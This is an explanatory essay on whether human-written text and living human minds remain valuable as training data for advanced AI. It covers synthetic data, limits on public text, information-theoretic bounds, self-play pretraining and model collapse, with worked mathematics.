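# Whether Human Thinking Stays Useful to Advanced AI as Training Data

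## What the question asks and how AI systems use data

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. To train one, developers feed an enormous amount of text to a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and an algorithm adjusts them when a prediction is wrong. The model learns to predict through this process, without programmers writing the rules. At first, people wrote nearly all of the training text, which included web pages, books, forum arguments, scientific papers and computer code.

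Models now generate much of the material that other models learn from (synthetic data, as opposed to human data), and in mathematics and programming a computer can often check an answer without a human reader. This raises two questions. Does human thinking still add anything to an AI system that is already very capable? If it does, would that give the system a reason of its own to want human minds to continue? A yes to the second question would reassure people who worry about powerful AI, but it doesn't follow from a yes to the first.

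### How developers build a language model

The work divides into pretraining, which gives a model its broad knowledge, and post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant.

In pretraining, the program reads a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A token is a short piece of text, about 0.8 of an English word on average. The algorithm then raises the probability of the token that followed, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens. Predicting well requires grammar, many facts, and some grasp of the reasoning in the text. This stage of training uses the most human thought, and the people who supply it are the least likely to have intended to. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts people who write web pages among the "data workers" behind these systems, and notes that many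 of them contribute without knowing it. Developers also shape the data by deciding which pages are good enough to keep.

Synthetic data has made the least headway in pretraining. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found no definitive evidence that it can fully make up for a shortage of real text. Mixing synthetic and real text sometimes speeds training five- to tenfold, but the final results are no better than with real data. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* reported a partial exception in May 2026. Models of 1.1 and 2 billion parameters learned more from synthetic text built on a limited human corpus than from an equal amount of fresh human text. Those models are small, and the synthetic text still depended on human text.

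Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text instead of answering questions. In an example from Lambert's (2026) textbook on post-training, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences and stopped.

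Post-training begins with fine-tuning on examples. The model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of requests paired with good answers, so it learns to answer requests. People used to write the answers. Lambert thinks synthetic data has largely replaced human-written answers, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems, because strong models write better answers than most people can supply in quantity. Synthetic datasets have also grown, from about 10 million tokens in Stanford's Alpaca (2023) to about 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3 (2025).

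The next stage is preference training, in which a person sees two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and developers then adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People contribute judgement more than text at this stage, but the judgement isn't always the annotator's own. Ziems and colleagues point out that a client or project manager often decides which values the annotators apply. AI feedback has replaced part of this work. Academic studies find that it performs about as well as human preferences, but Lambert reports that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

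The newest stage is reinforcement learning on checked results. The model attempts problems that have a verifier, such as a proof checker or a set of program tests, to tell right answers from wrong ones. Training then reinforces whatever the model did in the attempts that passed. At this stage, humans contribute only the problems and the checks. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a forecasting study from 2025, cites an estimate that tens of millions of tokens of human-made, checkable material led to trillions of generated tokens for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model. That is on the order of a hundred thousand generated tokens for each human one. Self-play, in which a system sets its own tasks or plays against itself, can work without the human problems too.

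People also still do much of the work of checking whether any of this succeeded. Models can score answers cheaply, but according to Lambert, people still have to write the benchmarks and their reference answers.

### Three things that go by the name "human data"

Recorded human data is the stored record of what people have already written, said or done. A trained model holds an imperfect, compressed version of it in its parameters, and the developer usually keeps the files. Fresh human data is what living people produce from now on, such as next year's research papers, product reviews and court cases. Living human minds are the source of fresh data and, unlike stored files, can answer a question nobody has asked before or react to something invented this morning.

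If everyone vanished tomorrow, recorded human data would last as long as the disks storing it, but there would be no new data and nobody to answer questions. Nobody disputes that today's models owe their abilities to human writing, but this is evidence only about the value of recorded data. An argument that a future AI would want people around needs evidence about the value of new data and of being able to ask people questions.

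New text from the web is a poor substitute for new human data because models now write some of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled more than five million pages from web crawls between 2019 and August 2026 and used automatic detectors to identify AI text, correcting for the detectors' errors. They estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages in the last crawl contained text that a model had written or edited, up from near zero before 2022. Since January 2025, the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year. It is lowest, at 11.6%, on the most heavily linked sites and highest, at 27.5%, on sparsely linked small-business and personal pages.

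These shares cover all pages on the web, including old ones. The share is higher among recent pages. Pew Research Center, using a single detector, found signs of AI authorship in over a third of the English-language pages published since ChatGPT's release. The estimate by Visokay and colleagues also counts pages that a person wrote and a model only revised, so its figure of a quarter of pages doesn't mean that AI supplied a quarter of the thought. The mixture is a practical worry for developers because repeated training on unfiltered model output can degrade a model, a failure known as model collapse.

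### Synthetic data with human data inside it

Neither "synthetic" nor "human" is a reliable label for training text. Much synthetic pretraining text consists of human pages that a model has reworded. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) describes experiments with one such collection, FinePhrase, which has about 338 million rewrites of educational web pages in each of four styles: lists of questions and answers, mathematics problems, tables and tutorials. The facts in a rewritten page come mostly from the original writer. The experiments also used natural text for comparison, and the researchers excluded every page dated 2023 or later to limit how much of that text was written by models.

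Human information can also reach a model indirectly. A model that invents a story without a source text still draws on the human stories in its training data. A reasoning model may learn only from its own checked attempts in the last stage of training, as DeepSeek R1 largely did, but it starts from a base model trained on a large amount of human text. Even a closed loop, in which a model learns only from its own output, begins with a model that was already trained on other data.

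Whether an experiment really used "no human data" depends on what the generating model was trained on, who supplied the starting examples, and who wrote the problems and the verifier. A program that learns a board game by playing itself from random moves needs little from people beyond the rules. A language model that writes its own mathematics exercises depends on more human input, including the text it was trained on. Such an experiment may show that *fresh* human data was unnecessary for that task, which is a real finding, but it does not show whether the recorded data was also unnecessary.

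### Instrumental value, marginal value and instrumental interest

A baker values eggs only as a means to making cakes. This kind of value is called instrumental value. The marginal value of eggs is what one more egg adds. If the baker has no eggs, one more may make a cake possible. If the baker already has thirty, one more adds close to nothing, even though cakes need eggs as much as before.

An instrumental interest is a reason to want something because it serves another goal. The baker has an instrumental interest in keeping the hens alive and laying for as long as she expects to need more eggs than the shelf holds and has no cheaper way to get them. If the shop next door starts selling a good substitute, she loses that interest, no matter how many cakes she made with the hens' eggs in the past. The eggs on the shelf stand for recorded human data, the eggs still to come for fresh human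 data, and the hens for living minds.

For training text, researchers can put numbers on marginal value. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, trained models of 14 million to 600 million parameters on varying amounts of text. They then fitted a formula for the loss *L*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text that it has not seen:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D + \eta D')^{\beta}}$$

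Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of fresh tokens, and *D′* is the number of tokens derived from them by repetition or paraphrase. η, which ranges from 0 to 1, is the value of a derived token relative to a fresh one. The other letters are fitted constants.

The last term is the part of the error due to a shortage of text. With no derived tokens and the fitted β of about 0.435, doubling the fresh text removes roughly a quarter of this part, and doubling it again removes roughly a quarter of what is left. The benefit of a single extra token falls much faster. For a model of the same size that already has ten times as much text, an extra token reduces the error by only about one twenty-seventh as much.

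Derived tokens also add less each time developers repeat or paraphrase a corpus, and the total gain levels off at a ceiling that is lower for larger models. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) repeats a rule of thumb from earlier work that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, but the gains shrink quickly after that.

These figures are limited because the models were tiny by current standards and the formula describes only the average token. A sentence reporting something that no other record mentions could be far more valuable than average to a system that needs that information.

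### How much human text there is

Estimates of the stock of public human text have risen since 2022, when Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published its first forecast. The summary of that forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?*, predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, and projected that training would use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Most of the increase came from two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web text can train models better than curated books and papers, which multiplied the estimate of good text by five, and models can be trained on the same data several times, which multiplied it by another two to five.

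*AI in 2030*, Epoch AI's update to that estimate, kept the stock at between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens but leaned towards the early end of the date range. It found that training could plausibly exhaust general public text before 2027, and that on current trends the largest runs would use the whole stock before 2030. The date depends heavily on whether developers train smaller models on more text than would make the best use of their computing budget. They often do, because smaller models are cheaper to run afterwards, and this uses up the stock sooner.

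According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), web text grows by about 3% a year, while the computing power used for pretraining quadruples. On a stock of 300 trillion tokens, 3% growth adds 9 trillion tokens a year. By Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI alone was generating about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or more than 36 trillion a year. The comparison is rough, but that is roughly four times as much text as the whole public web was gaining.

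"Running out" here means running out of public text that a model has not yet seen. This excludes private messages, which Villalobos and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to use at scale for legal reasons. It also excludes images and video, which might enlarge the public stock of data tenfold or more. Models may still have more to learn from text they have already seen. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* calls human text "underutilized rather than exhausted" because models learned more from the same pages by training on synthetic versions of them.

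Late 2026 falls within the forecast window, but outsiders have no good way to tell whether the largest training runs have reached the limit. Stanford HAI notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the dataset sizes for several of their largest models.

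## What new information a model can make from its own output

Two results from information theory limit what a model can learn from its own output, but they rule out less than they appear to. Both results are true. They make precise the argument that training on this output can't teach a model anything new, because the output depends only on the model's training data, its program and some random numbers.

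### Why a closed loop seems to create nothing

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin, and the only record of the result is a note reading "heads", written by a witness who is right nine times out of ten. A model could turn the note into a news report, a dialogue and a thousand quiz questions, but someone who read all of them should still be only 90% sure that the coin landed heads.

Mutual information, written *I*, measures in bits how much one thing reveals about another. The note carries about 0.53 bits about the toss, where a certain answer would carry 1 bit. Under the data processing inequality, no rewriting can raise that number. If *W* is the state of the world, *X* is the data that someone collected about it, and *Y* is the result of any computation on *X*, then

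$$I(Y;W) \le I(X;W)$$

This holds for every computation, with or without random steps, as long as nothing else from *W* gets in along the way.

The matching result does without probabilities. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string *x*, written *K(x)*, is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* and stops. A million digits of π look patternless, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can compute them. For any computable function *f*,

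$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c$$

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *x*. Running a program on some data can't give a result more complex than the data and the program together, apart from that constant. Synthetic data is exactly such a result.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google's AI lab DeepMind, is hard to reconcile with this. It started from random moves and knew only the rules of each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reported that within 24 hours it was playing chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) at a superhuman level, and that it beat a world-champion program in each. The rules of chess fit into a few hundred bytes, and the training algorithm is also short. The finished network has tens of millions of parameters, which encode openings, the relative value of pieces and long-term strategy, none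 of which people had programmed in. Yet by Kolmogorov's measure the network contains almost no information, because a short program can produce it.

### Information for a learner with limited computation

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, trace the puzzle to a hidden assumption in both classical measures, that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules by searching every possible game, and would gain nothing from AlphaZero's network. No real computer can finish that search, so a real player does gain from the network, which holds the results of thousands of hours of computation on the rules.

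Their replacement measure starts from compression. One way to send a dataset *X* to someone is to send a model of the data first, followed by whatever details the model fails to predict. Finzi and colleagues consider every program *P* that assigns probabilities to possible datasets and runs within a time limit *T*. They pick the one that makes the whole message shortest:

$$P^* = \arg\min_{P}\;\big\{\,|P| + \mathbb{E}[\log_2 1/P(X)]\,\big\}$$

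Here |*P*| is the length of the program in bits, and the other term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data once the receiver has the program. Epiplexity is |*P*\*|, the length of the model part. The remainder is the time-bounded entropy, the part of the data that stays unpredictable to anyone with that much computing power.

A string of random coin flips has almost no epiplexity. No program can predict the flips, so the best model is a very short one that treats all strings as equally likely, and nearly the whole message is entropy. The string 01010101… has little epiplexity and little entropy, since a tiny program predicts all of it. Epiplexity is high only when a long program predicts the data much better than a short one can. English text has high epiplexity because a model that has learned spelling predicts it fairly well, and one that has also learned grammar and the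 habits of storytelling predicts it better.

Finzi and colleagues produced all three cases with a toy system, a cellular automaton made up of a row of 64 cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so one byte is enough to specify any of them. The researchers trained language models to predict what the row would look like 48 steps later. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly. With rule 30, they made no progress because the result looked like noise. With rule 54, they kept improving slowly as computing power grew, and the measured epiplexity was high. All three rules are the same length and ran for the same number of steps.

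Deterministic computation can therefore create structure for a limited learner to learn, although it may also create only noise. Rearranging data can have a similar effect. In another experiment, models trained on records of the same chess games saw either the moves first or the final position first. The second order is harder because the model has to work out how the game reached that position. It produced more epiplexity, and models trained on it were later better at judging who was winning in a given position.

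Less has been proved about epiplexity than these experiments might suggest. Finzi and colleagues prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that the epiplexity of some data grows with the logarithm of its size, which is very slow. The large values come from training neural networks and measuring how far and for how long their error falls, and the easier of the two methods gives only a rough estimate. Epiplexity also depends on how much computation is available. For rule 54, it dropped abruptly once a model had enough computation to simulate the automaton step by step, because the model no longer needed learned shortcuts. A far more powerful system might need fewer shortcuts for other data too, although Finzi and colleagues doubt that anyone could ever have enough computation to simulate the natural world in this way.

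Data can have high epiplexity without its structure being useful for a given task, and data with low epiplexity can still be valuable. A telephone directory has very little epiplexity because its digits look random, but it is useful because nobody can work out a stranger's number by thinking. Text also consists mostly of detail that a model can't predict. Finzi and colleagues give a formula for the case of ample computing power. With constants fitted to language, it gives about 11 gigabytes of structure and about 330 gigabytes of unpredictable detail for a trillion tokens. Some of that detail is arbitrary word choice, but some is names, dates and measurements that a reader may badly need.

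### Self-play that starts from random programs

AlphaZero had the rules of a game to work with, but language, pictures and sound have no such rulebook, so it is less obvious what a system could practise on. Bloem (2025), in *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, suggests using random computation and explains why it might help. A monkey hitting keys at random will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare on a typewriter, but it will produce them sooner on a computer, because there it only has to type a program that prints them, and language is regular enough for that program to be shorter than the works themselves.

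Passing random input through a computer adds regularities, some of which also appear in real data. For example, which letters are common varies from sequence to sequence, but in most sequences a letter that is common near the start is also common near the end. A model that trains on the output of many random programs averages out the differences between sequences and keeps the general patterns. Bloem calls this trading computation for data.

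Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, added a way to search for the programs worth learning from. Their system, published in September 2026, consists of two small language models with the same design, both with random parameters at the start. The *generator* writes programs, and the *learner* trains on what those programs print. A round of training goes as follows:

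1. The generator writes a batch of programs in a very simple language. Its eight basic instructions move along a row of memory cells, add or subtract one, loop, read and print. Ten more are shortcuts for common combinations.
2. A universal Turing machine runs the programs. This is a minimal computer that can carry out any computation if it gets the right program, so the search covers, in principle, every process that a computer could simulate. In practice the researchers capped its time and memory.
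3. The learner practises predicting each next byte of the output, as in ordinary pretraining.
4. The generator receives a reward for each program and becomes more likely to write programs like those that scored well.

One program from these runs adds one to a cell, then repeatedly prints the cell and adds two to it. It prints 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. Programs can also read random bytes, so a single program can print many different sequences.

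The choice of reward decides whether any of this works. Rewarding programs whose output is hard to predict would fail, because the generator could score well by printing noise. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward programs that push the learner further in a direction in which it has already been moving:

$$r = \big|\,\langle \nabla L(y;\theta_{\text{now}}),\; M \odot (\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \rangle\,\big|$$

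The gradient ∇*L* describes how the learner's parameters θ would have to change to predict the output *y* better. The bracket on the right is the change in those parameters since the halfway point of training so far, and *M* rescales each parameter by its current step size. Output the learner already predicts well has almost no gradient, so it gets almost no reward. Noise has a gradient, but it points in arbitrary directions, so noise also gets little reward. The reward is highest for output that extends something the learner has recently learned.

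The researchers then tested the learner on real data it had never trained on, including web text, photographs, recorded sound, melonies, computer code and DNA. Its predictions improved steadily on all of these as self-play continued and the models grew. The improvement followed a power law, as it does in ordinary training on human data.

To find out how much the generator contributed, Cowsik and colleagues replaced it with programs drawn at random from the same language. The figures below give the average number of bits that learners with a million parameters needed per byte of data. Lower is better, and guessing blindly among the 256 possible bytes takes 8 bits.

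| Test data | Self-play | Random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| C source code | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Recorded sound (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Access to every possible program is of little use without a way to find the good ones. By round 512, the generator had found programs that print Fibonacci-like, geometric, quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found no such programs among 164 million drawn at random. To check whether the generator's output improved during training, they trained new learners on programs from earlier and later stages. The later programs had higher epiplexity and led to better predictions on text, sound and images.

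The learner could also pick up a new task from examples in its input, without ever having seen a description of the task. After enough examples, it reversed strings and looked up entries in a made-up dictionary almost perfectly. With addition, it first copied earlier numbers, then made less confident predictions, then got the lower half of the digits right, and after about eight examples was adding correctly.

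These learners are still very bad at language. Ordinary models trained on text average roughly one bit per byte or less, so 5.34 bits is closer to blind guessing than to their performance. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than current commercial systems, and nobody knows whether the curves continue at larger sizes. Training on artificial grammars, which people designed to resemble language, gave better results than self-play on text and code but worse results on images and sound.

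"Zero data" also needs qualifying. The learner never trained on natural data, but the researchers used its scores on web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate. They picked the reward after trying several alternatives, and the ten shortcut instructions come from patterns common in programs written by people. This is a tiny amount of human input compared with a library of text, and the random programs used the same shortcuts. The results for images and sound are cleaner evidence because the researchers didn't use those data to tune the main settings.

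### Does this help a model that already has human text?

Human text contains general patterns as well as facts, so artificial structure is useful to developers only if it adds to what that text already provides. Several groups have tested whether it does by briefly training a model on abstract sequences before training it on text.

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) warmed up language models by training them on grids of coloured cells that evolve under randomly chosen rules. A warm-up on 164 million tokens of these grids reduced perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, by up to 6% after later training on text. It helped more than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, researchers reproduced a gain of 5.4%, then changed the scale of some of the random numbers from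 which training starts. That change alone improved the model without a warm-up by 9.0%, and the warm-up no longer gave an advantage.

They also tried spending part of a fixed computing budget on synthetic sequences instead of text. This never improved the prediction of text, even when the model had only 100 million tokens of text and had to reread them many times. Training on the synthetic sequences did help when it was done with extra computation and text was very scarce, at 50 or 100 million tokens, but the benefit was gone by a billion tokens.

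Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, got a more favourable result with larger models, of 500 million to 7 billion parameters. Warming up on sequences of matching brackets raised average scores on tests of reading, science and common sense in most of their comparisons, and a 3-billion-parameter model needed at least 21 billion fewer tokens of ordinary training data to do equally well. The gain disappeared when they left web text out of the later training. These findings don't flatly contradict the negative result, which concerns how well a model predicts text. But Yamaguchi and colleagues didn't vary the starting numbers, the change that erased the earlier gain.

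Cowsik and colleagues found a similar head start in their own models. After self-play, a model finished learning from a set of sound recordings after 320 million tokens instead of 496 million. The difference in quality was much smaller at the end of training than at the start, and the comparison leaves out the compute used for self-play. So far, generated structure can replace some of what models learn from human text, chiefly when text is scarce, because a model with plenty of text gets most of the same structure from it.

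### The part that computation can't supply

A shogi network can't play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, even though the same AlphaZero program learned both games. What each network learned follows from the rules it was given. In a board game those rules are also a complete description of the world, so there is nothing left to find out by looking. The real world is different, and Cowsik and colleagues build this difference into a formula for the loss *L*:

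$$L = E + A/N^{\alpha} + B/D_c^{\beta} + C/D_u^{\gamma}$$

*E* is the error that no model could avoid, and the next term shrinks as the number of parameters *N* grows. The last two terms split the usual single term for the amount of data. *D_c* is the supply of contingent information, meaning facts about one particular world or population. *D_u* is the supply of universal structure, such as copying, recursion and composition, which helps prediction in many unrelated domains. Human text adds to both, while self-play adds only to *D_u*.

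Suppose, for illustration, that the first two terms total 1.0 for a model of fixed size, and that what the model doesn't know about its world adds 0.8. Missing universal structure adds another 1.6 at first, and each tenfold increase in self-play halves that amount.

| Amount of self-play | Error from missing structure | Error from missing facts | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 3.4 |
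| 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

Self-play can never push the loss below 1.8. At a thousand units, unlimited further self-play would lower the loss by only 0.2, whereas observing enough facts about the world to halve the contingent term would lower it by 0.4.

The data processing inequality implies that a closed loop that starts with no information about *W* ends with none, however much structure it discovers. AlphaZero doesn't violate the inequality, because everything it learned followed from rules it already had.

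The formula is an interpretation that nobody has tested directly. Cowsik and colleagues fitted a simpler curve to each type of data, and they never varied the amount of contingent information to check whether the loss changed as predicted. Taken literally, the formula gives an infinite loss for a model with no contingent information, so they treat that term as part of a constant. Their main evidence for the importance of universal structure is that loss falls about as steeply with self-play as with training on natural data. For text, the exponent that measures this steepness is 0.123, compared with published values of 0.048 to 0.099. But two loss curves can be equally steep even if one loss is much higher than the other, and the published values come from other models and other ways of encoding the data.

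A model can also get new facts after training from material a user gives it, though these facts come from outside the model. With unlimited input, it might in theory learn any domain by reading alone, and Cowsik and colleagues accept that the floor needn't apply in that case.

Similar reasoning applies to a model that rewords human pages. Rewording can't add facts about the world, but it can make the facts already on the page easier to learn. In the formula, this raises the *useful* supply of contingent information. That would explain why paraphrases helped in the experiments on limited text and why their benefit levelled off. Self-play that starts from a pretrained model is a different case, because the model already holds many facts.

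### Which facts only people can supply

A model can have contact with the world without contact with people. Lee and colleagues describe text as a lossy record of human cognition and of the world it describes. People are much easier to replace as a source of information about the world than about human cognition.

When someone records a compound's boiling point or a river's height, the information usually comes from an instrument. An AI system with its own instruments and laboratory could take the reading itself. The human DNA sequence in Cowsik and colleagues' tests is contingent, so self-play could not produce it, but a machine can read it from a sample. At present, people build most of the instruments, choose what to measure and report the results. Machines might learn to do this work, which doesn't depend on information that exists only in human heads.

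Raw measurements have a drawback as training data because much of their information can be unpredictable detail. Finzi and colleagues estimated that such detail, including the exact brightness of each pixel, made up more than 99% of the information in a set of small images that a model had generated to resemble photographs. Text had the most learnable structure, or epiplexity, of the data they compared. A writer who describes a street has already left out nearly everything about it that doesn't matter. This helps a learner, but programs may be able to do it too. The estimated epiplexity of images rose considerably when a program first converted them into larger learned units.

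Facts about people are harder to get without people, though many don't require anyone's cooperation. Cameras can record where people walk, sales records what they buy, and microphones how they pronounce a word. Other facts depend on convention, such as what a piece of slang means or who owns a house. People make these true by treating them as true, and they can change them. A system could learn them by observation, but only while there was a society to observe.

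That leaves what a person knows but hasn't shown, such as what was said in an unrecorded conversation, why they left a job, whether their pain is worse than yesterday, or what they would think of a treatment that didn't exist until this week. For now, the usual way to find out is to ask them. Brain recordings might one day reveal some of it, but those also require a living person.

How much new information a person's answer gives a system depends on how well the system can already predict it. If the system has no idea whether the person will say yes or no, the answer provides one bit. If it can predict the answer 95% of the time, the answer provides only about 0.29 bits on average. Better models trained on recorded human data would therefore reduce the value of asking, but not to zero unless people became perfectly predictable. Whether a human mind could be compressed into such a model is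 a separate dispute.

How useful these facts are also depends on the system's goal. Knowing what people think is often useful for designing medicines for them, selling to them or trying to carry out their wishes, but rarely for predicting the weather or proving theorems. If there were no people left, a system would no longer need to know what anyone was about to buy or vote for.

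## What happens when models are trained repeatedly on model output

The data processing inequality limits what models can gain from training in a closed loop, but they can also lose information that was in the original data. When this loss builds up over generations of models trained on one another's output, researchers call it model collapse. It is probably the best-known argument that AI will always need people, because if models decay when they train on their own text, someone has to keep supplying human text. The decay is real, but most known remedies don't require living people.

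### How rare cases disappear

Suppose a model has learned from a library in which one sentence in a thousand is about beekeeping. It writes a thousand sentences, and the next model learns only from these. Even if the first model reproduces the library's proportions exactly, there is a 37% chance that none of the thousand sentences mentions beekeeping. The second model would then have no evidence that the topic exists, and neither would any later model trained the same way. The sample could also contain two beekeeping sentences by chance, which would make the topic look twice as common as it is. The topic's share can keep rising or falling with each new model as long as it is above zero, but it can't recover once it reaches zero.

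*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) shows that if each model learns its data perfectly and every dataset has the same size, only one outcome eventually remains. An outcome that starts with probability *q* disappears with probability 1 − *q*. If beekeeping started with a probability of 1 in 1,000, it would disappear in an average of 999 runs out of 1,000, and in the remaining run the model would write about nothing else.

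Sampling error of this kind is the main cause of collapse, and two other errors can add to it. A model may be too simple for its data, like a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks, and the training procedure may introduce bias. Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

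### The simplest case, worked out

A Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, is fully described by its mean μ and its variance σ², which measures its spread. Take *n* samples from one, fit a new Gaussian to them, throw the samples away, take *n* samples from the new Gaussian, and so on. Fitting by maximum likelihood means choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. The best mean is the sample average *x̄*, and the best variance is

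$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar x)^2$$

This comes out slightly too small on average, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. The size of the shortfall follows from an identity:

$$\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2 = \sum_i (x_i-\bar x)^2 + n(\bar x-\mu)^2$$

The left side averages *n*σ². The last term averages σ², since the average of *n* samples has variance σ²/*n*. That leaves (*n* − 1)σ² for the middle sum, and dividing by *n* gives the expected variance of the next generation:

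$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma_{t+1}^2 \mid \sigma_t^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\sigma_t^2$$

With *n* = 100 samples, each generation keeps 99% of the variance on average, so about 37% is left after 100 generations. Larger samples slow the decay but don't stop it. With 1,000 samples, about 90% would be left after 100 generations.

Statisticians often divide by *n* − 1 instead of *n* to remove the bias, which keeps the expected variance constant across generations. Shumailov and colleagues use this unbiased estimate in their theorem, and the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the errors multiply. For example, a variance that rises by half and then falls by half ends at 75% of its starting value. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) calculates that the logarithm of the variance falls by about 1/*n* per generation on average. The expected variance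 stays constant because a few runs with very large variance offset the many that shrink. The same effect makes the maximum-likelihood case worse than its average suggests. With *n* = 100, a typical run has only about 13% of its variance left after 100 generations.

### What happened to language models

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first fine-tuned it on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on that kind of text from 115 to 34. They then had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each 64-token block in the training set, which produced an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next generation. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

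"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" (Shumailov et al., 2024) reports an experiment in which each language model was trained on text generated by the previous one. When none of the original text was kept, later models' perplexity was 20 to 28 points worse. When a random 10% of the original text was mixed in at every generation, the damage was minor. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with church architecture, the fifth-generation model listed languages, and the ninth listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

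This experiment probably made collapse look worse than sampling error alone would. The models generated text by beam search, which selects highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random, so it removes unusual wording at every step. Penalizing repetition didn't help and roughly doubled the perplexity.

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, examined which parts of language decline first. Five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters each generated 3,000 texts, trained on them, and repeated this for a total of eleven generations. In GPT-2, the smallest, question marks fell by 92% and passive verbs by 56%, while words such as "however" and "moreover" more than doubled. Some standard measures of complexity rose, so the text looked more sophisticated even as it lost much of its grammar. Across the five models, the number of grammatical layers a feature needs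 predicted its decline better than its rarity did (rank correlations of 0.54 and 0.23), so rare features are not the only ones at risk. Exclamation marks are one exception to this pattern, since they need hardly any grammar but nearly disappeared in GPT-2.

### Adding model output instead of replacing human text

In the harsher half of the first experiment and in the second, each generation's output replaced the earlier data. On the web, though, old pages mostly stay up when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacement with accumulation, in which each model trains on the original data plus everything earlier models wrote.

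The experiments used language models of 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous training data, the error on held-out stories rose in every round, and by the eighth round one model was writing about "Grandma's possibilitant". When the output was added to the existing data instead, the error stayed level or fell. Adding output also gives later models more data, so in a control experiment the dataset grew just as fast but contained only the latest model's output. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, which means that keeping the original stories made the difference.

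Results for other kinds of data were more mixed. Error stayed roughly constant for a model of molecular shapes, but it still rose slowly for a model of human faces, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

The mathematics of accumulation is short enough to give in full. Suppose each model only has to estimate a mean, and the sampling error of one batch has variance *v*. The first batch is real. After that, every batch comes from the latest model, so it is centred on that model's estimate, error included. Let *e_t* be the error after *t* rounds and *u_t* the new sampling error in batch *t*. Averaging all *t* batches equally gives

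$$e_t = \frac{(t-1)\,e_{t-1} + (e_{t-1}+u_t)}{t} = e_{t-1} + \frac{u_t}{t}$$

The old error never goes away, but each new error counts for less because it enters a larger pool. Variances of independent errors add up, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(e_t) = v\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{t^2}\right) \;\to\; \frac{\pi^2}{6}\,v \approx 1.645\,v$$

When each round's data replaces the previous round's, every round adds the full variance *v*, so the variance after *t* rounds is *tv*. In the control condition, where the data is purely synthetic but its amount grows each round, the variance is *v*(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*t*), which grows without limit, but only logarithmically in *t*.

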